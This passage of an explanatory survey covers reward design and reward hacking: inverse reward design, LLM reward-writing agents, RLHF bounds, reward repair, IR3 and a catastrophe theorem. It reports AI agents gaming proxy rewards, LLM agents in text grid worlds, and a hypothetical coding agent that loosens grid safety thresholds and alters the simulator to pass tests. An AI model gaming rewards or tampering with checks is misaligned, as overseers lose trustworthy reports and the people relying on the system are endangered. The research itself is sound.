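Another test is to hold back one map, predict which proxy Alice will write for it, and compare the prediction with what she writes. This can expose a wrong β or a neglected feature. It cannot distinguish the five explanations of her Friday drives, because they all predict the same behaviour. To choose among them, somebody has to decide which of her judgements to trust. They might, for instance, give more weight to what she says about grass on a quiet Monday than to what she does in a hurry on Friday.

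Researchers can test whether evaluators' partial view distorts their ratings by having people rate a random sample of episodes twice, first from what they normally see and then from the complete record. If the ratings drop once the hidden steps are visible, fixing the reward requires better observations rather than more ratings of the usual kind.

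## Comparing inference with engineered reward pipelines

To use inverse reward design (IRD), Alice needs a prior, a model of how she writes rewards, and enough computing power to plan for many rewards she never wrote. She could instead write a reward, watch the robot and fix whatever looks wrong. An engineered pipeline like this can catch mistakes that affect the robot's behaviour during development, but not her zero weight for lava, because that mistake has no effect on a map without lava. Inference mainly gives her a record of which parts of the reward she never tested.

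### Handing trial and error to a language model

Language models can now do much of the trial and error that Booth and colleagues found experts using. Eureka, a 2023 system, has a language model write several reward functions as code. It trains an agent on each, keeps the best function, and gives the language model statistics on each part of the reward for revising the code. These statistics don't show whether a humanoid robot pushed a package to its destination or threw it there.

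*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks and write reward code with a term for each. After training, GPT-5 evaluates videos of the robot, scores each subtask and explains the score. It then revises the subtasks and the code. The cycle runs five times.

In one example, a humanoid's subtask was to place both hands on a package, but it pushed the package with its chest. GPT-5 scored the subtask at 0.5 out of 1, then multiplied the reward for moving the package by a contact measure that is zero unless both hands touch the package. The robot had learned to deliver the package within the first two rounds, but its rating for following the instruction was only 0.30 at that point. Later revisions raised the rating to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

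The table shows average results for 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. "Alignment" is the rating for following the instruction, and "success" is the share of attempts that reached the goal.

| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
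| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On two tasks that Lee and colleagues studied more closely, adding the video analysis raised the alignment rating from 0.35 to 0.82. However, the ratings came from GPT-4.1, which watched the same kind of video and was made by the same company as the model that RDA uses for its analysis. If both models overlook a fault, RDA won't correct it and the rating won't reflect it. The ratings also cover behavior only in the simulators where RDA had tuned the rewards, so they support RDA as a better form of trial and error but give no evidence about new environments.

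RDA also takes a lot of compute, because each run trains 20 policies for a tabletop task and 40 for a humanoid one. It works poorly when subtasks conflict. In a basketball task, for example, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it.

### Deciding what to measure

Shi and Knox propose a more systematic workflow, which starts before anyone writes a reward. The designer lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both turn out to be ways to minimise time, which trip duration can measure.

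The next step uses a graph of which variables cause which others to remove redundant measurements. The designer can leave a variable out of the reward if the chosen variables already account for all its causes. Suppose harsh braking and sharp steering are the only causes of passenger discomfort. A passenger survey costs 10 units, measuring braking costs 2 and measuring steering costs 3. The cheapest choice is to measure braking and steering, for a total of 5. A standard network-flow algorithm finds the cheapest selection for larger graphs. But if potholes also cause discomfort and the graph omits them, the reward won't account for them.

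The last step narrows the possible weights by asking the designer to compare pairs of outcomes. For n weights and a tolerance of ε, the number of questions grows roughly as n × log(n/ε). With five weights, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 raises n × log(n/ε) from 31 to 43, so ten times the precision takes only about 40% more questions.

The outcomes in these questions can be hypothetical. Alice could say whether she would rather cross one cell of lava or twenty of grass, even if no map with lava exists. Her answer would fill the gap her proxy left, but only if someone had thought to list lava as a variable.

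Shi and Knox report no experiments, and their bound is on the number of questions rather than the reward lost. The bound also assumes that every answer is correct, so one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true weights. The same could happen in IRD if Alice made one mistake and the robot assumed she was a perfect designer.

### Which versions of RLHF have proved bounds

Kim, Zhang and colleagues note in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* that only a few algorithms for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) have guarantees that relate performance to the amount of data.

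Pacchiano, Saha and Lee published an online algorithm in 2023 that learns from human comparisons. In each round, it keeps a list of policies that could still be the best, picks the two that would be most informative to compare, and asks a person to compare trajectories from them. Its total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average regret per round. The proof assumes that the true reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

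Other algorithms with guarantees work offline, from a fixed set of comparisons, and are designed to be pessimistic about behaviour that the data cover poorly. They also assume a particular model of human choice, and the guarantees may fail if people don't fit it, as Kim and colleagues point out. Their method avoids such a model by turning each comparison into a linear constraint on the reward. They prove that the learned reward generalises to comparisons of new pairs of trajectories. The proof doesn't bound the regret of a policy trained on that reward, which Fluri and colleagues showed can still be large.

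Kim and colleagues also learn from demonstrations. Their method finds a set of rewards under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to optimal. With N demonstrations, S states and A actions, the behaviour falls short of optimal by at most about √(S × A / N), if the demonstrations cover the relevant situations well enough. But an agent that optimises one of these rewards may still do badly by the true one. A reward of zero for everything meets the condition perfectly, so they add a rule for selecting a more useful reward from the set. The method also assigns zero to anything the demonstrator never did. If Alice never drove on lava, it would give lava the same zero that she wrote in her proxy.

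Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how strongly to optimise a flawed reward model, which none of the results above shows. Their paper, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, considers *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. Increasing n raises the proxy score, but also makes the winner more likely to be a response that the proxy overrates. They state a theorem that, as n grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction once. A developer could then use some responses with known true rewards to look for the peak and set n there.

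The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the top 1% of responses by proxy score have a true reward of 2, the next 9% have 0, the next 40% have 1, and the rest have 0. If best-of-n picks the response with the highest proxy score, the average true reward is 0.42 with one response, 0.67 with four, 0.48 with 17 and 1.27 with 100, so it has two turning points. The result holds for best-of-n if true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, which is the usual picture of reward hacking.

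### Repairing a proxy with comparisons

Alice's proxy contains useful information even when it is wrong, and standard RLHF makes no use of it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested whether it is better to start from a flawed proxy or to learn a reward from scratch. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a learned correction to the proxy:

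repaired reward = proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here g is a neural network that can adjust the reward for any action a that leads from state s to state s′. The correction starts at zero. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from a reference policy, such as an imitation of a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask a person to compare trajectories from the two policies.
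4. Refit g to all the comparisons so far.

Comparisons alone don't determine how to correct the reward. On the first lava map, Alice's proxy ranked the lava route above the grass route, and she would prefer the grass. The network could lower the lava route's score or raise the grass route's. Raising the score for grass would make the robot too fond of grass elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore train g with a loss that has three terms:

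loss = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. L⁺ penalises any correction to either trajectory in a pair that the original proxy ranked correctly. For pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, L⁻ penalises corrections to the trajectory the person preferred. Lowering the score for lava is then the way to fit Alice's choice with the smallest penalty. This works best when the proxy's mistakes are scores that are too high. Since they aren't always, the two penalties get weaker as comparisons accumulate.

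### What the repair method guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that a variant of PBRR has the same √T regret bound as the algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, up to a constant factor, under the same assumptions. The variant compares the current policy with the reference policy only when that comparison is nearly as informative as the best one available. Otherwise it compares the most informative pair of policies. Finding that pair is infeasible in large problems, so the version they tested always uses the reference policy, and the bound does not cover that version.

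For the simpler version, a different theorem shows that if the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The current policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so none of its trajectories can rank below a reference trajectory. The comparisons cover every such pair and the repaired reward agrees with all of them, so the same holds in the true ranking. The theorem assumes that people make no errors in their comparisons and judge a trajectory by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. It does not show that the policy will ever stop changing, or that it will be the best one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example in which the method settles on an option that beats the reference policy but misses a better one, because neither policy ever tries it.

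### Tests against learning from scratch

The tests used four simulated tasks in which optimising the proxy leads to bad behaviour.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts financial cost first | Saves money at the expense of health | 1,521 |
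| Traffic control | Rewards average speed | Cars block the on-ramp so that others can't merge | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Agent stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

After two rounds, PBRR earned substantially more true reward than every alternative in three tasks and matched RLHF from scratch in traffic control. With nine repetitions per method, it beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round of each task except traffic control. No alternative significantly beat it in any task after the first round of comparisons. PBRR outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks.

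The tomato task shows why learning a reward from scratch can fail. After 1,800 comparisons, RLHF had learned that trajectories with more visits to tomatoes are better, so it rewarded every step on a tomato cell. The agent then stood on one tomato indefinitely, although the true reward counts only the first visit. An earlier method that also adds a correction to the proxy reward failed because it compared the agent's trajectories only with one another. They all headed for the sprinkler, so the comparisons gave no information about the tomatoes elsewhere.

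Both parts of PBRR mattered. With only the ordinary comparison loss, PBRR overvalued whatever the reference policy did. The quality of the reference policy mattered much less, and a randomly initialised one worked about as well. The proxy reward had to contain some information, since PBRR failed on the tomato task when it started from a random reward function.

These results favour starting from a proxy, but a program generated every comparison from the true reward. Two rounds of the pandemic task take 12,482 comparisons of complete pandemic histories, each 192 steps long. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting so many from experts would cost too much. Doubling the noise in the program's answers worsened performance in the tomato task. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy deteriorate, so that reward still contained some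 exploitable errors.

### The objection to inverse reward design

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues object that IRD assumes the designer's reward produces near-optimal behaviour, which is untrue in all four tasks. The objection is correct for these proxies. Suppose a designer's true reward for blocking the on-ramp is either 2 lower or 2 higher than for letting cars merge, with both equally likely beforehand. If she writes the average-speed proxy and the agent blocks the ramp in training, IRD with β = 1 assigns an 88% probability to her preferring a blocked ramp.

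But a designer who watched the result would probably change the reward. IRD assumes she has already revised it by trial and error until the behaviour in training looks right, while PBRR can start from a first draft. IRD can also use comparisons. If in one comparison the designer prefers a trajectory in which cars merge, IRD's probability that she likes blocked ramps falls from 88% to 50%, and a second such answer lowers it to 12%. The experiments did not include IRD, so it is unclear which method would need fewer comparisons.

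Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also argue that people find it hard to supply a prior over rewards, whereas PBRR needs only one proxy. But PBRR still outputs a single reward function. If neither policy encounters lava, no comparison shows how to correct the reward for lava, and the robot has no record that this information is missing. PBRR is better suited than IRD to fixing mistakes, unless they stay hidden during training.

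### What each method guarantees

The table compares the main methods. "Active IRL" is Villin and colleagues' method of choosing environments for demonstrations, and "supervised inference" is Schwarzer and colleagues' method of learning from tasks with known rewards.

| Method | What people supply | Proved result | Main assumptions | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRD | A proxy, its training environment and a prior | Adding the same features to every trajectory doesn't change the posterior; no performance bound | Designers tend to write proxies that work in training | Grid worlds, a simulated robot arm and simulated driving |
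| Inverse Q-learning (IQ-Learn) | Demonstrations | Same solution as the older nested method | Finitely many states and exact knowledge of the demonstrator's choices | Language models with three billion parameters |
| Active IRL | Demonstrations in chosen environments | Worst-case loss falls roughly as 1/n over n rounds | Linear reward and a demonstrator with known β | Simulated mazes, 100 on the list |
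| Supervised inference | Behaviour from tasks with known rewards | Approaches the best average performance possible from the behaviour | New tasks and people resemble those in training | Simulated robot arm |
| Reward repair (PBRR) | A proxy, a reference policy and comparisons | Average regret falls roughly as 1/√T, for one variant | Reward linear in known features, Bradley–Terry choices | Traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators |
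| RLHF | Comparisons | The same rate for one online algorithm; other bounds for some offline ones | The same for the online algorithm; good data coverage for offline ones | Commercial language models |

Whether a method has a theoretical guarantee depends on the particular algorithm, not on whether it uses inference or an engineered pipeline. Some forms of RLHF have a regret bound, while IRD has none, so proofs are not a reason to choose IRD.

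The bounds are also hard to compare. The bound for active IRL limits the loss in any listed environment, including those without demonstrations. The bound for PBRR applies to a single environment where a person keeps answering questions. IQ-Learn's theorem shows that two calculations give the same answer, but not that the answer is what the demonstrator wanted. The theorems don't cover most of the versions that researchers ran on the largest problems, because those versions use neural networks or skip a step that takes a lot of computation.

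### Inferring what a language model learned to pursue

Inverse methods have reached large language models mainly as a way to inspect the results of RLHF. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start with a model before and after RLHF and infer a reward that would explain the change. They assume that RLHF multiplies the probability of each response by an amount that depends exponentially on its reward:

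P(after) ∝ P(before) × exp(reward / β)

If RLHF made one response four times as likely and left another unchanged, the first response's reward must be β × log 4 higher than the second's. A separate network is trained to estimate these rewards. It sees sets of responses to the same prompt, one from the model after RLHF and the rest from the model before it, and learns to score the one from the later model highest.

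Next, a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents another network's activity as a few active features at a time, splits this score into additive contributions. Beigi and colleagues then examine a small set of known reward-hacking responses. They flag a feature as a likely cause if it raises the reward of these responses by at least two standard deviations more than usual. Developers can then retrain the model on the remaining features or penalise the flagged ones.

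In tests covering over-optimisation of an artificial reward, unnecessarily long answers and excessive refusals, the recovered rewards correlated at 0.89 or higher with the training rewards. The flagged features identified hacked responses with more than 90% precision. Retraining reduced the hacking and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level.

IR3 starts from behaviour and recovers the proxy reward that shaped it, whereas IRD starts from the proxy. IR3 gets its information about what people want from the hacked examples, so someone has to recognise a kind of hacking before the method can trace it. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards could explain the same change in behaviour. They aim to find one that explains it, which may not be the reward the developers used.

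### Language-model agents in small grid worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied reward hacking directly by turning classic grid worlds into text. Each environment gives the agent an *observed* reward and separately records a *hidden* reward for what the designers wanted. The agents received the grid and a list of actions, but no description of the goal. In the supervisor task, a shortcut crosses a hazard, and the observed reward penalises taking it only when a supervisor is present. The tomato task has the same kind of sprinkler as before.

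| Model | Supervisor: observed | Supervisor: hidden | Tomatoes: observed | Tomatoes: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

Most of the gaps are large, but not all of them show deliberate exploitation. In the supervisor task, the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, which suggests they missed the hazard rather than exploited the supervisor's absence. A good hidden score can be just as misleading. In a task that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored highly because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.

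Withholding the goal explains part of the problem. In a boat race where agents should complete laps, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to do so raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.4 without that instruction. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause, but they tested this in only one environment and with one model.

Training smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward raised that reward without improving the hidden one, and sometimes made the hidden one worse. The models started out competent enough to find a rewarding routine quickly, and then stopped exploring before they found a safer one. Larger models, prompts to explore and a bonus for randomness did not solve this. The four models in the table date from 2025, so their scores do not describe the strongest current systems.

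None of this work runs full IRD on a language model, and the IRD tests described in earlier sections used only small simulated tasks. One obstacle is computation, because planning for each alternative proxy can mean training a new agent. Lee and colleagues used 50 million simulator steps to train one policy for a tabletop task. At that rate, the exact calculation that Mindermann and colleagues ran with 10,000 proxies would take 500 billion steps, 500 times as many as a complete run of RDA. Sampling fewer proxies would reduce this number, but no theorem bounds the resulting error.

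### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

The gridworld agents did little harm because they weren't very capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective tends to cause disaster. The paper calls an objective *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent achieved them. In its main example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A developer could forbid both actions, but there are too many other loopholes to list in advance.

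The formal argument compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot with random, untrained behaviour falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable robot that optimises a random reward function rearranges the world in some arbitrary way, which is probably terrible. A catastrophe is any result below a chosen threshold between these two levels. The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

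information ≥ D / p

D measures how far the threshold is above what an arbitrary reward would achieve, and is roughly proportional to the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The number p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Dividing by p matters because most specific outcomes turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to provide many alternatives.

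For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary reward achieves 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy must contain 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. That would be feasible, but according to the paper, D is probably far larger. An outcome for the coding agent is everything it will ever observe, which could take terabytes to describe, so the proxy could have to contain millions or billions of terabytes.

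The most questionable assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning one tells you nothing about the others. Alice's preferences violate this assumption because a single weight sets her reward for every lava cell on every map, and ten such weights fit in a few hundred bits. The paper extends its theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, but the groups must still be independent of one another.

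It also argues that grouping would not help much, because a group may be no easier to reach than a single outcome. This assumes that the outcomes in a group are possible or impossible together. Suppose instead that a group contains five billion acceptable outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being possible. The agent could then reach at least one of them more than 99% of the time, so dividing by p would hardly increase the information needed. A broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" seems closer to this case. The theorem therefore shows that specification is hopeless if preferences don't generalise, but whether they generalise well enough remains the main question.

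Another assumption is that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy exactly. The paper proves that weaker optimisation can be safe and useful. If some default policies are better than others and the agent stays close enough to default behaviour, some proxy will do better than the harmless default, however little information proxies are allowed to contain. In RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the original model limits optimisation in a similar way. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right amount of optimisation, and stricter limits reduce what the agent can achieve. The claim that the results apply to any objective from a modern industrial pipeline is therefore true only if developers also let the agent optimise without such limits.

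The theorem also assumes that the objective stays fixed. A robot that uses IRD to compute a posterior once and then maximises the mean reward has a fixed objective, so the theorem applies to it as much as to any other pipeline. The paper suggests continued learning of human preferences as one possible remedy. The theorem does not cover a robot that keeps asking Alice and updating its posterior, so how much harm such a robot could do between questions remains open.
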